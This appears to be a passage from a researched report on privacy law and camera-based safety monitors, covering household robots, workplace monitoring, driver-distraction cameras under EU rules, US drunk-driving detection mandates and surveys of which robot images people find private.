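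A controller relying on legitimate interests must show that the interest is lawful and real, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people filmed do not outweigh it. The EU's Court of Justice applied these tests in 2019 to cameras in the shared parts of a Romanian apartment building. It told the national court to consider whether the cameras could run only at night, or obscure images of areas that did not need watching. Under the same reasoning, a robot's maker would have to explain why it needed sharp video if a blurred clip or a distance reading would do.

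The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published guidelines on video devices in 2020. It expects controllers to delete most security footage within a few days, and to give stronger reasons the longer they keep it beyond 72 hours. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is about 60 times as long as 72 hours, so the two periods are compatible only if video recordings don't count as logs.

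### A cleaner, a guest and the street

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". In 2014, the Court of Justice interpreted the same exemption in an earlier law, in the case of František Ryneš. Ryneš had mounted a camera under the roof of his home in the Czech Republic after attacks on the house. It covered his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. The recorder overwrote its oldest footage when the disk filled up, and nobody could watch the footage live. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording led to two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera's legality.

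The court held that the exemption did not apply because a camera that covers a public space, even partially, points outwards from the private setting. Recording to a ring buffer did not change this. The court also noted that Ryneš could invoke his legitimate interest in protecting his property and family. Losing the exemption meant he had to follow data protection rules, but it did not in itself require him to take the camera down.

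Suppose a household robot in France saves two minutes of video at every alarm and sends the clips to its maker, which uses them to check for false alarms and to train its next monitor. In one week, the clips show the owner's cleaner, a guest asleep on the sofa and people walking past the open front door.

| Person filmed | Owner's responsibility | Maker's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | probably none under the GDPR | controller for its own uses |
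| Cleaner | disputed under the GDPR, but employment duties may apply | controller for its own uses |
| Passers-by | possibly a controller, following *Ryneš* | controller for its own uses |

The maker's position is the clearest. The household exemption protects individuals, and under the GDPR's preamble the regulation still covers companies that supply the means for household processing. If the maker only stored clips on the owner's instructions, it would be a processor, with fewer duties. Because it decides to check alarms and train models, it is a controller for those purposes.

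The maker cannot rely on its contract with the owner to process data about the other three groups, since none of them signed it. It would need their consent or a legitimate interest. Checking for false alarms seems a fairly strong interest if the maker blurs the clips and deletes them soon. Training is a weaker one, because the maker could use test homes or volunteers instead, and a sleeping guest would hardly expect the clips to be used that way. The cleaner's consent would carry little weight if she might lose her job for refusing. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including one confirming that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. A company would still have to weigh that interest against the guest's.

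The owner's legal position depends on how the camera captures the street. Ryneš aimed a fixed camera at a footpath, whereas the robot glimpses the street when somebody leaves a door open. A court might find the glimpse incidental. But the Ryneš judgment refers to surveillance that covers a public space "even partially", so a cautious maker would black out everything beyond the doorway before saving a clip. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advises people who employ staff at home, such as cleaners, to tell them about cameras and not to film them continuously.

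In 2019, the Court of Justice ruled that an online clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By analogy, an owner who fell outside the exemption might share responsibility with the maker for recording passers-by and sending the clip, but the maker alone would be responsible for training on it.

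When a home robot sends no data off the device, a guest it records has no one to hold responsible under the GDPR, even if it saved hours of footage of her. The maker receives no data, so it is not a controller, and the duty to build in data protection applies only to controllers. The household exemption covers the owner. On-device processing keeps the footage from the company's staff, but the host can still watch it.

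Where data protection law does not cover recording inside a home, other laws have to protect people. In Taiwan, a court convicted a husband under criminal law for recording his wife through a robot vacuum. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter. The European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had violated her right to private life because its law at the time gave her no remedy. European states must therefore protect people from such recording even where data protection law does not apply.

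### Workplaces

The AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools from their faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work mostly does not cover monitors that protect workers from robots. The Act does not treat fatigue or pain as emotions, and its preamble mentions systems that detect tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A robot that slows because someone has turned away is reacting to posture. Software that labels the same worker "angry" and tells the supervisor is inferring an emotion, and would need the safety exception. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of workers' stress. The ban depends on what the software infers,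 so the same camera can supply both a lawful monitor and an unlawful one.

National law often gives workers more say than the AI Act's duty to inform them does. In Germany, the elected works council has a right of co-determination when an employer introduces technical equipment for monitoring behaviour or performance. German courts apply this right to equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A robot's safety cameras would probably be covered if they stored footage of recognisable workers. A laser scanner that measured only the distance to the nearest object might not be, which gives employers a practical reason to choose one.

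Two French cases show how regulators treat excessive monitoring. In December 2024, the CNIL fined an estate agency €40,000 for continuously filming employees, with sound, in a space where they worked and took breaks, and for using software that logged their supposed inactivity. The company had not carried out an impact assessment. In September 2025, the CNIL fined the Paris department store La Samaritaine €100,000 over cameras disguised as smoke detectors in its stockrooms. The store had installed them because it was worried about theft, and they also recorded sound. The CNIL accepted that an employer may hide cameras in exceptional circumstances, but only temporarily and after documenting why.

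Neither case involved a robot, but both suggest that a real purpose does not excuse constant recording, and that adding a microphone makes the recording much harder to defend. The fines are small, and for a large employer €100,000 may be less than the cost of redesigning a monitoring system.

### The United States

Illinois has the best-known biometric privacy law in the United States. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, voiceprint, iris or retina scan, or scan of hand or face geometry. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or three years after the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one without showing that the collection harmed them.

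In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan made without a release was a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law. Under that ruling, a company whose warehouse robot scanned the faces of 60 workers ten times a day for 250 days without releases would have faced as much as $150 million in damages for negligence alone. In August 2024, the legislature amended the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind, which reduces the company's exposure to $60,000.

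The law is poorly suited to safety monitoring. It excludes photographs and does not list gait or body shape. A company could store months of silent video, or the kind of depth data that identified most backpack carriers in MMGait, with less risk under this law than if it computed one face template, though data minimisation would usually favour deleting the video and keeping something smaller. Even face data may be exempt if they cannot identify anyone. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for Meta on that ground over numerical "signatures" that Meta's software had made from faces in photographs.

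California's consumer privacy law is broader. It protects employees, and its definition of biometric information includes gait patterns that contain identifying information. It requires larger businesses to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purpose. Most other state privacy laws do not cover people as employees. Maryland's, which took effect in October 2025, limits collection to what a product needs to provide what the customer requested. A maker could argue that footage for a live safety check meets this test, but that argument seems much harder to make for footage used to train the next model.

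Wiretap laws concern sound. Federal law allows a person to record a conversation if one participant agrees, while California and about ten other states generally require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations. A living-room robot that records two guests talking privately while its owner is upstairs could breach even the federal rule, because neither the robot nor its owner is part of the conversation. Removing the microphone from the thermal fall detector that Junca and Junca tested would reduce this legal risk, although sound helped the detector find hidden falls.

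Workplace notice rules vary by state. Connecticut requires employers to give staff written notice before monitoring them electronically, including with cameras. New York's rule, in force since 2022, covers telephone, email and internet use. Transport companies have to adapt their monitoring policies to each jurisdiction, according to *Fleets, cameras, and AI* (Scirica, 2026). A manufacturer that sells the same robot in every state faces a similar problem, and the simplest solution is to meet the strictest rules everywhere.

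The federal government can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete videos it had reviewed unlawfully, along with the models and algorithms it had derived from them. A similar settlement could require a home-robot maker to delete models it had already trained on improperly used footage.

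### South Korea's rules for moving cameras

Most camera laws are designed for fixed cameras that can have a sign beside them. South Korea amended its Personal Information Protection Act to cover cameras on robots, drones, vehicles and people, effective September 2023. A business may film people in public places with a moving camera if it has one of the law's ordinary grounds, such as consent. It may also do so if it makes the filming obvious, people can refuse, and nobody who was aware of it has refused. The filming must then stay within a reasonable scope and not unfairly harm anyone's rights. The business can signal that it is filming with a light, a sound or a notice. It may not film in toilets, bathhouses or changing rooms, except in emergencies such as rescues.

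A recording light is a cheap addition to a delivery robot, though the Unitree G1 lacked one. The right to refuse recording is harder to put into practice, because the robot needs its camera to avoid hitting the pedestrian who waves it away. The robot could choose not to save the footage, but only if it could recognise a refusal and link it to the right person without identifying her.

South Korea has also loosened its rules on raw video. Developers normally have to blur or otherwise anonymise faces before they reuse footage for training. In 2024, the country's privacy regulator began granting selected robot and self-driving companies temporary exemptions to use unblurred footage, on conditions such as controlled access and a ban on using it to identify people. The companies argued that blurring removes cues that help a machine predict a pedestrian's movements, such as where the pedestrian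 is looking. In November 2025, the government announced plans to allow raw video more generally in the development of self-driving cars.

The masking experiments support that argument only in part, because some masking methods barely affected how well software detected people. None of the experiments measured whether software could predict a pedestrian's next step from her gaze. The Korean approach would be easier to judge if companies had to publish how much accuracy they gained from the raw footage.

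South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires operators of "high-impact" AI to keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe. This duty does not extend to footage of the public.

### Whether any logging law demands video

Lawmakers have explicitly required video elsewhere. A 2023 US Federal Railroad Administration rule requires passenger trains to carry cameras facing the track and the driver's cab, and to store the latest 12 hours of footage. US accident investigators had called for cab cameras after a 2008 collision near Los Angeles that killed 25 people, in which the engineer had been texting. By contrast, the AI Act requires records of "events" and the Machinery Regulation requires data on decisions, a difference that seems significant.

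Standards bodies appear to read the AI Act the same way. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, organises its general requirements around events and covers input data in its part on remote biometric identification. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, describes an AI logging standard that records time stamps, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. Under that standard, only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage.

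California comes closest to requiring video from a self-driving car. Its Vehicle Code requires the car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. The code does not mention cameras, but for most self-driving cars the sensor data would include camera images. This event-triggered recording captures little of ordinary life. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum for the time after the impact, when a person can still be harmed, as in the San Francisco case, where the taxi dragged the pedestrian after the first collision.

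Germany's road traffic law requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store 13 kinds of data, none of them images, on occasions such as accidents. The data include position, speed, software status, commands sent from outside the vehicle and the delay in the data connection. Records of those commands and the delay would have helped to settle whether the Waymo operator in the school bus case saw an outdated picture.

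Investigators' needs support a broader reading of the EU duties. A log of decisions can omit a mistake in perception, as it would have in the San Francisco case, so an authority could reasonably argue that the image was part of the "decision-making process". Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish investigators by what they can examine. The maker can examine the model, and the company using it can examine logs. A regulator who arrives afterwards often sees only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and can reach only low-confidence conclusions without the maker's help. The regulator has even less evidence if nobody kept the inputs.

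The case against keeping video is that it holds far more data than a log of the monitor's decisions, and the GDPR lets a company keep personal data for a legal obligation only as far as necessary. A monitor that logged ten decisions a second at 100 bytes each would produce about 32 GB in a year. One camera at 2 megabits per second would produce about 7.9 TB, 250 times as much, and its video would show every worker on every shift. The Machinery Regulation does not mention images, so a manufacturer that kept a year of video to comply with it would have trouble showing that it had to.

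The narrower reading seems right for continuous video but less convincing for a few images around an emergency stop or a collision. An authority might need those images, and keeping them would be easier to justify under the GDPR. A company that kept them for the minimum period the law requires would still have to restrict access, blur bystanders where it could, and avoid using the images for anything else.

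The duties to record and the limits on recording rarely contradict each other on paper, and Article 19 gives way to data protection law where the two conflict. In practice, a company unsure of what an authority will demand may keep everything, because the authority can notice a missing record more easily than an excessive one. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) is about hiring software, but it describes a related tension in that parts of traditional product-safety regulation are hard to reconcile with protecting fundamental rights. A safety assessor checks whether the machine conforms to safety rules and does not consider whether a bystander objects to being filmed.

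Liability law may have more influence on recording than either set of rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't. A company that never recorded video has none to disclose, but the court can still presume a defect if the injured person faces excessive technical difficulty in proving the claim and can show that a defect is likely. A manufacturer confident in its robot would then want images from the seconds around the accident to defend itself. That interest might justify saving a clip after a collision, but it doesn't justify recording the household on days when nothing happens.

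## Driver-facing cameras in cars and trucks

Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the European Union has had to include a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The system usually uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. EU law requires carmakers to keep the data inside the system and delete it immediately. The rule is therefore probably the largest real-world test of whether a safety monitor can work while storing almost no data.

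### Why the driver still has to watch the road

Many cars can steer, brake and keep their distance on a motorway, but their software makes mistakes, and the driver has to notice and take over immediately. If a driver at 130 km/h needs two seconds to look up, understand what is wrong and brake, the car travels 72 metres before it begins to slow. The same is true of a driver reading a phone in an ordinary car, but assisted driving seems to make looking away more tempting. In 2021, Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that drivers looked at the road less while using Tesla's Autopilot than just after taking back control.

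Carmakers first checked drivers' attention by measuring whether their hands put a small force on the steering wheel. But a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading, and one American company sold a clip-on weight that imitated a hand. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot's checks might not prevent misuse. A camera gives more direct evidence of where the driver is looking, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

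### How the camera finds the gaze

Small lamps beside the camera shine near-infrared light, which people cannot see, on the driver's face, so the picture looks much the same day and night. Software finds the face and the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses their positions to calculate how far the head has turned. Each lamp also makes a small reflection on the surface of the eye. When the eye rotates, the pupil moves much more than the reflection does, so the software can use the gap between them to tell which way the eye has turned. It combines this with the position of the head to trace the driver's line of sight and checks where it ends.

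The method works in the dark and, in theory, through sunglasses, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitaler Aufpasser* (2026), a German news agency report. Eyes differ by a few degrees from person to person, so the software has to adjust to each driver.

Recording where a driver is looking takes far less data than recording the images. A camera that takes 30 one-megapixel images a second produces about 30 MB a second. Two gaze angles per image, at four bytes each, come to 240 bytes a second. A warning system needs even less, because it uses only the part of the cabin the driver is looking at and how long they have been looking there.

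The camera's position affects how many people it records. The French government's explainer on Service Public describes a camera behind the steering wheel, which would capture mainly the driver. The new Mercedes CLA has one above its central screen (Ismail, 2026, *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn't Far Behind*), where it may also capture the front passenger.

### What the EU rule requires

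Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, which also covers buses and trucks, sets the detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) define a zone that begins 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. If the driver looks into that zone for too long, the car must give a visual warning and either a sound or a vibration.

| Speed | Longest look down before a warning | With allowance for difficult conditions | Distance covered in the shorter time |
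|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 7.5 s | 33 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 7.5 s | 82 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 5 s | 49 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 5 s | 126 m |

A phone on the driver's lap is well inside the warning zone, but a touchscreen may be outside it. If the screen is 70 cm in front of the eyes and 25 cm below them, the driver looks down only about 20 degrees to read it, and the rule does not require a warning no matter how long that takes. The rule also does not require a warning when the driver looks at a passenger or out of a side window.

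Repeated short looks away from the road can also escape detection. A driver who repeatedly reads a phone for three seconds and looks up for one has her eyes off the road three-quarters of the time. The carmaker chooses the tolerance that determines whether the timer restarts each time she looks up.

Depending on the car, drivers can switch off the warnings or the whole system, but only until the next start. Carmakers may add stricter warnings than the EU rule requires. Some of the complaints in the *Ostfriesen-Zeitung* are about cars with such warnings, which beep when the driver glances briefly at the scenery or the children in the back.

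The official test probably does little to discourage false warnings. At least one test driver, by default without glasses, a hat, a mask or a beard, looks at a series of places such as the lap, the gear shifter and the glove box. The car fails if it repeatedly gives no warning when the driver looks at any one of them. The annexes require carmakers to minimise false warnings, but the test counts only missed ones. A carmaker that wants to be sure of passing therefore has a reason to make the system oversensitive.

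### What the closed loop leaves open

The annexes allow the system to use camera images but not to identify anyone in the car. It may "only continuously record and retain data necessary for the system to function", and must operate within a "closed-loop system". The parent law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), is stricter, requiring the system to delete the data immediately after processing and barring third parties from access at any time. An earlier EU rule on drowsiness warnings, in a text published by the Austrian Parliament, has nearly the same closed-loop wording. The approach may spread beyond Europe. In March 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a version based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules.

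Very little data should count as "necessary" for the basic warning, perhaps the current image and a timer. But the annexes also let carmakers adapt warnings to earlier events and the driver's behaviour. This requires storing data, such as how often the driver looks down, and it is unclear how long a system can keep that data without breaking the duty to delete.

The limits apply to the warning system, not the camera. A car could use the same camera to recognise a driver's face, load her seat settings, and later warn her about using her phone. The annexes forbid the warning system from identifying her, but another function may do so if the carmaker has a legal basis under general data protection law. Her name and gaze data could then be on the same computer, separated only by the carmaker's software.

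The gap is larger when the car partly drives itself. A carmaker may have the distraction system switch off automatically while a driver-assistance system with its own "appropriate" driver monitoring is active. The annexes set no privacy conditions for this substitute monitor. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026) reports that the Netherlands has become the first EU country to approve Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving. A driver using such a system could be watched by a different monitor, under different data rules, when monitoring matters most. General data protection law would still apply, but it allows a company to keep footage if it can justify doing so.

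The ban on third-party access also depends on who counts as a third party. Under the GDPR, the controller is not a third party, so a carmaker acting as controller could argue that the ban does not cover its own engineers. The closed-loop requirement should defeat this argument, since sending data to the factory takes it outside the loop, but the annexes do not define "closed-loop".

Future versions of the rule may require more data about drivers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) commits the European Commission to work on further requirements by July 2027, including for repeated glances, body movement and cognitive distraction, in which a driver's eyes are on the road but their mind is elsewhere. Counting repeated glances requires perhaps a minute of gaze angles, but detecting cognitive distraction might require pupil size, blinking or heart rate, which reveal more about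 a person's health and mood than gaze direction does.

### Evidence for accident investigators

Deleting the images destroys evidence. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An inward-facing camera showed the operator repeatedly looking down, and the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a phone had distracted the operator. Under a strict closed loop, investigators would have had to establish the distraction without the video.

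The same investigation found that Uber rarely reviewed its operators' footage. Investigators could use the recording to explain the death, but it did not prevent it. An immediate warning might have made the operator look up. If a company uses only one of the two, warning operators seems better than recording them.

EU law requires all new cars to have an event data recorder, a separate device that gives investigators some of the information they need. It saves speed, braking, position and the activation of safety systems around a collision, much like the image-free logs described earlier. Authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis, and the recorder must not store anything that identifies the car or its owner. If it also recorded whether a distraction warning had sounded in the last few seconds before a collision, investigators would learn much of what they want from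 video without an image of the driver.

### The criticism of July 2026

When the rule took effect, it drew sharp criticism on social media under the slogan "Big Brother fährt mit" ("Big Brother is riding along"), Knauth (2026) reports in *Automobilindustrie*. The protest seems to have stayed online. Germany's data protection authorities replied that they saw no general breach of the law. A spokesman for the federal commissioner said the rule met data protection requirements to the extent that it bans passing data to third parties and requires deletion.

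This reply is about the text of the law and gives no sign that the authority had inspected a car to see what the system stores. The spokesman added that the data protection authorities of the German states can check compliance and use coercive measures in serious cases. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can also test samples of car models and order recalls.

The American magazine Reason wrote in September 2026 that it was not clear how regulators would enforce the closed loop, and Ismail points out that demanding one is very different from enforcing it. The annexes support these concerns. The official test checks only warnings, and the documents a carmaker must submit describe the system's inputs, functions and limits, but carmakers are not explicitly required to submit proof of deletion.

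Such a test would not be hard to design. A technician could drive the car for an hour, look down every few minutes, and then search the camera unit's storage for images or gaze records. Checking what leaves the car would be harder, because modern cars send a lot of encrypted data over their own mobile connection. The carmaker would have to let the inspector read the data before encryption, which researchers did with Unitree's humanoid without the maker's help. Inspectors would also have to repeat the test after software updates, since a car that deletes everything when it is approved could behave differently a year later.

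Talus (2025) replied to a member of the European Parliament as chair of the European Data Protection Board in *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment of In-Car Video*. She treated the distraction warning as a case where a human decides with help from a machine, so the GDPR's special rules on fully automated decisions do not apply. She also told organisations that use in-car cameras to assess their own role and risks. Her classification seems right for a warning beep, which the driver can ignore.

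### Do the warnings prevent crashes?

The Commission estimates that distraction causes between 10% and 30% of crashes in Europe. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technology centre, told the German news agency dpa in July 2026 that field studies show systems that warn distracted drivers can improve where drivers look. He added that there was still no proof that they lower accident risk in real traffic.

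The lack of proof is not surprising, because crashes are rare. If distraction plays a part in 20% of crashes and the warnings prevent a quarter of those, crashes would fall by 5%. To detect that drop reliably, researchers would need about 6,000 crashes in each of two groups of cars, one with the system and one without. If one car in 100 has an injury crash each year, each group would need about 600,000 cars for a year. Europe will soon have enough equipped cars, but a requirement for emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists took effect on the same day, so researchers will struggle to separate the two effects. They will need only crash records and a list of which cars have which systems, not footage.

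Truck fleets have used driver-facing cameras for longer, and their evidence is less favorable to privacy because fatigue events fell most when information left the cab. Fitzharris and colleagues studied an Australian trucking fleet in 2017, using cameras that detect drowsiness from the driver's eyelids. In the first phase, the cameras only recorded. In the second, they also set off a sound and a vibration in the cab, and fatigue events fell by 66% from the first phase. In the third, staff outside the truck also reviewed the events around the clock and managers contacted the drivers, and events fell by 95% from the first phase.

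The study ran its phases one after another without a control group, so drivers may simply have improved with time. One of the researchers worked for Seeing Machines, a company that makes such cameras. The study also counted moments of drowsiness, not crashes.

A study with a control group supports the same conclusion. Bell and colleagues (2017), mostly at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, followed 315 vehicles at two companies for about two years. Some drivers got warning lights in the cab after harsh manoeuvres such as hard braking. Others got the lights and also watched videos of their risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them. The odds of risky driving fell about 48% further in the coached group than in the control group. They fell 14% further with the lights alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

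The lights in that study responded to the vehicle's movement and came on after the event, so they are a weaker test of the EU system than the Australian warnings. Still, both studies suggest that a fleet gives up some safety by keeping all data in a closed loop inside the cab, and they are the clearest evidence of this so far.

It is less clear that supervisors need to see the video. Neither study separated the effect of coaching from that of the footage. A supervisor who knew only that a driver had set off four drowsiness alarms since midnight could still phone her and tell her to rest. The fleet would need the time and type of each alarm, and perhaps the last few seconds of video if the driver disputed it. A trial comparing coaching based on alarm counts with coaching based on video clips would show whether the footage adds anything. Private drivers have no supervisor, so the comparison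 hardly matters for them.

### The United States: detecting impaired drivers

American law calls for a more ambitious monitor but regulates its data much less. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 directs NHTSA to require technology in new cars that passively (without any action by the driver) detects an impaired driver or an illegal blood alcohol level, and then prevents or limits driving. The section sets no limits on what the system may record, how long the carmaker may keep it or who may receive it.

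In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress. At the time, the agency had found no product on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It listed cybersecurity and privacy among the issues it must address before proposing a rule.

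NHTSA also warned that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. One error in every thousand trips would come to about 227 million a year, well above its estimate, so the agency presumably assumes that the system would not judge every trip separately.

Because drunk driving is rare, even an accurate detection system could stop more sober drivers than drunk ones. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. A system that correctly judged 99.9% of both impaired and sober drivers would stop about 127 million impaired trips and 227 million sober ones, so nearly two-thirds of the trips it stopped would have sober drivers.

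These errors would also give the carmaker a reason to keep the images and readings behind every lockout. A driver can ignore an unjustified beep, but if her car won't start when she needs to get to hospital, she and her lawyer will want to know why. The errors would probably also affect the same people repeatedly. Someone whose eyelids droop because of a medical condition might have to tell the carmaker about it to get her car working. In Europe, a lockout would look much more like a fully automated decision than a warning does, and the safeguards that Talus found unnecessary for the warning could apply.

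How much a drunk-driving detector reveals about the driver depends heavily on its sensor. NHTSA has supported research since 2008 on sensors that measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin. Such a sensor would reveal whether someone had been drinking, which is sensitive, but not their face, mood or passengers. A camera that infers drunkenness from eye movements and swerving must observe far more and may confuse it with tiredness or illness. In June 2026, according to *Reason*, the agency asked for comments on a study of a prototype that would combine gaze, heart rate, lane position and distance to other vehicles.

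Congress remains divided about the mandate, which critics call a "kill switch". On 22 January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected by 268 votes to 164 an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would have barred spending on the mandate (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). According to Carscoops, a car news site, 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats voted against the amendment.

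Opponents did better in committee. On 4 June, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transport funding bill with an amendment that blocks money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). The committee sent the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9170* (2026), to the full House the next day. The amendment will have no effect unless it is in the final law.

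NHTSA missed its original deadline of November 2024, and the law allows an extension of up to three years. *Reason* reported in September that the agency was aiming for 2027. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column opposed to the mandate, reported in late October that NHTSA had still issued no rule. The delay gives Congress or the agency time to add a closed-loop clause like Europe's. Such a clause would answer much of the surveillance objection, but not the objection to a car that can refuse to drive.

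### Footage that left the car

In April 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared customers' videos through the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees told Reuters about pictures of crashes and road rage, a video of a naked man walking up to a car, and a video of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. The video of the child spread quickly through an office in San Mateo, California. Some other former employees said they had seen sharing only for legitimate work purposes.

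Tesla collected the footage to train its driving software, and the staff who labelled it needed to see it. The company told customers in its privacy notice that camera recordings were anonymous and not linked to them or their cars. But seven of the former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made. For a car in its owner's garage, that location is nearly as identifying as a name and address.

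The EU's closed-loop rule would not have prevented this, because it covers only the system that watches the driver and the reported videos came mainly from outward-facing cameras. Tesla is more cautious with its cabin camera. According to the owner's manual, images from it do not leave the car unless the owner turns on data sharing.

| What left the car | Source of the data | Covered by the EU closed-loop rule? |
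|---|---|---|
| Videos shared by Tesla staff | mainly outward cameras | No |
| Driving scores sent to data brokers | braking, speed and similar records | No |
| Robotaxi video given to police | outward cameras, sometimes the cabin | No, as there is no driver to warn |
| Clips of truck drivers sent to managers | add-on cameras in the cab | Not if the camera is separate from the required system |

A car can collect and share data about its driver without a camera, as the driving scores show. Ismail cites a 2024 *New York Times* investigation that found General Motors, Honda and other carmakers had shared such scores with data brokers. Some brokers sold the information to insurers, who used it to raise customers' rates. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed an order banning General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

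A closed loop on every camera would have kept the Tesla videos from reaching the labellers, but it would also have kept Tesla from learning from ordinary drives, including those where its software made a mistake. As a compromise, a car could send a few seconds of outward video around a hard braking or a driver's sudden takeover, with faces and number plates masked before the video leaves the car. A closed loop is much easier to justify for the driver-facing camera, because a carmaker can develop the warning with paid volunteers, and once it works it needs no footage from anyone's car.

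Robotaxis have cameras both outside and inside. The companies use the cabin camera to check that passengers are safe and have left nothing behind. Waymo has told riders that its microphones are on only while riders are speaking to support staff. In April 2025, a researcher found an unreleased page in Waymo's app suggesting that the company might use cabin video, linked to a rider's identity, to train generative AI. Waymo replied that the page contained placeholder text that did not reflect the feature's purpose.

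Police have sought video from driverless cars for their investigations. A San Francisco police training document, which the news site Motherboard published in 2022, told officers that the cars record their surroundings continuously and could provide leads. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that it had found nine search warrants for Waymo's video in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona. In 2025, Los Angeles police published Waymo video of a hit-and-run to ask the public for help. These requests may have been justified, and a warrant at least requires a judge's approval. But a fleet that films every street it drives on also records people who were never suspected of anything, and police can ask for that video only because the company has kept it.

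A robotaxi company could apply much of the closed-loop idea to its cabins. Software in the car could check for a forgotten bag or an unfastened seat belt and send only the result. Staff would see live video when a passenger pressed the help button or the car detected a crash, and a light in the cabin would show that someone was watching. Police could then obtain video of an emergency but not of every ordinary ride. The company would be less able to investigate complaints, such as one passenger's accusation against another made a day later. A ring buffer that kept encrypted cabin video for two or three days would cover most of those cases, but police could also obtain that video with a warrant served within that time.

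## Surveys, interviews and field studies of the people being watched

A safety monitor protects people only while they leave it on and stay within its view. Whether they do depends on how they feel about the camera and whether they had a choice. Most researchers have asked people for their opinions, and only a few have observed what people do. These opinions depend heavily on whether a person owns the machine or only lives or works near it.

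### Which pictures feel private

In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, the Bonn researchers who had a robot search for furniture using tiny images report two online surveys in which they asked people which images they would tolerate. They recruited participants through social media and mailing lists, and the average age was about 27.

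In the first survey, 66% of the 62 participants said they would not let robots scan everything clearly in private spaces such as a bedroom or office. The participants then compared a colour image, a depth image and a "semantic" image, in which software colours each region by the type of object it shows. About 77% thought the colour image could violate their privacy, while 67% thought the depth image would protect it and 52% thought the semantic image would.

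These impressions are a poor guide to what software can extract. In the MMGait experiment, software identified 93% of backpack carriers in the small search from depth data alone. Someone who sees only a grey shape in a depth image may conclude that the person can't be recognised. A maker that switches to depth cameras could therefore win customers' trust without giving them the anonymity they expect.

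The participants also saw a face and an identity card at six resolutions, from 384 by 384 pixels down to 8 by 8. They most often chose 32 by 32 as acceptable for privacy and 16 by 16 as guaranteeing it, though only 17 people chose 16 by 16 for one picture and 18 for the other. Opinions varied so much that no single setting would suit most households.

In the second survey, 149 people looked at frames from ten drives by a real robot through places such as an office and a living room. On each drive, the robot approached a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat on a screen. For each distance, participants chose the highest resolution at which the image contained no private information, and the highest at which it contained private information that nobody could recognise. The table shows the most common answers.

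| Distance from the private item | No private information | Private information not recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| more than 3 m | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 m | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 m | 16 × 16 or 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |

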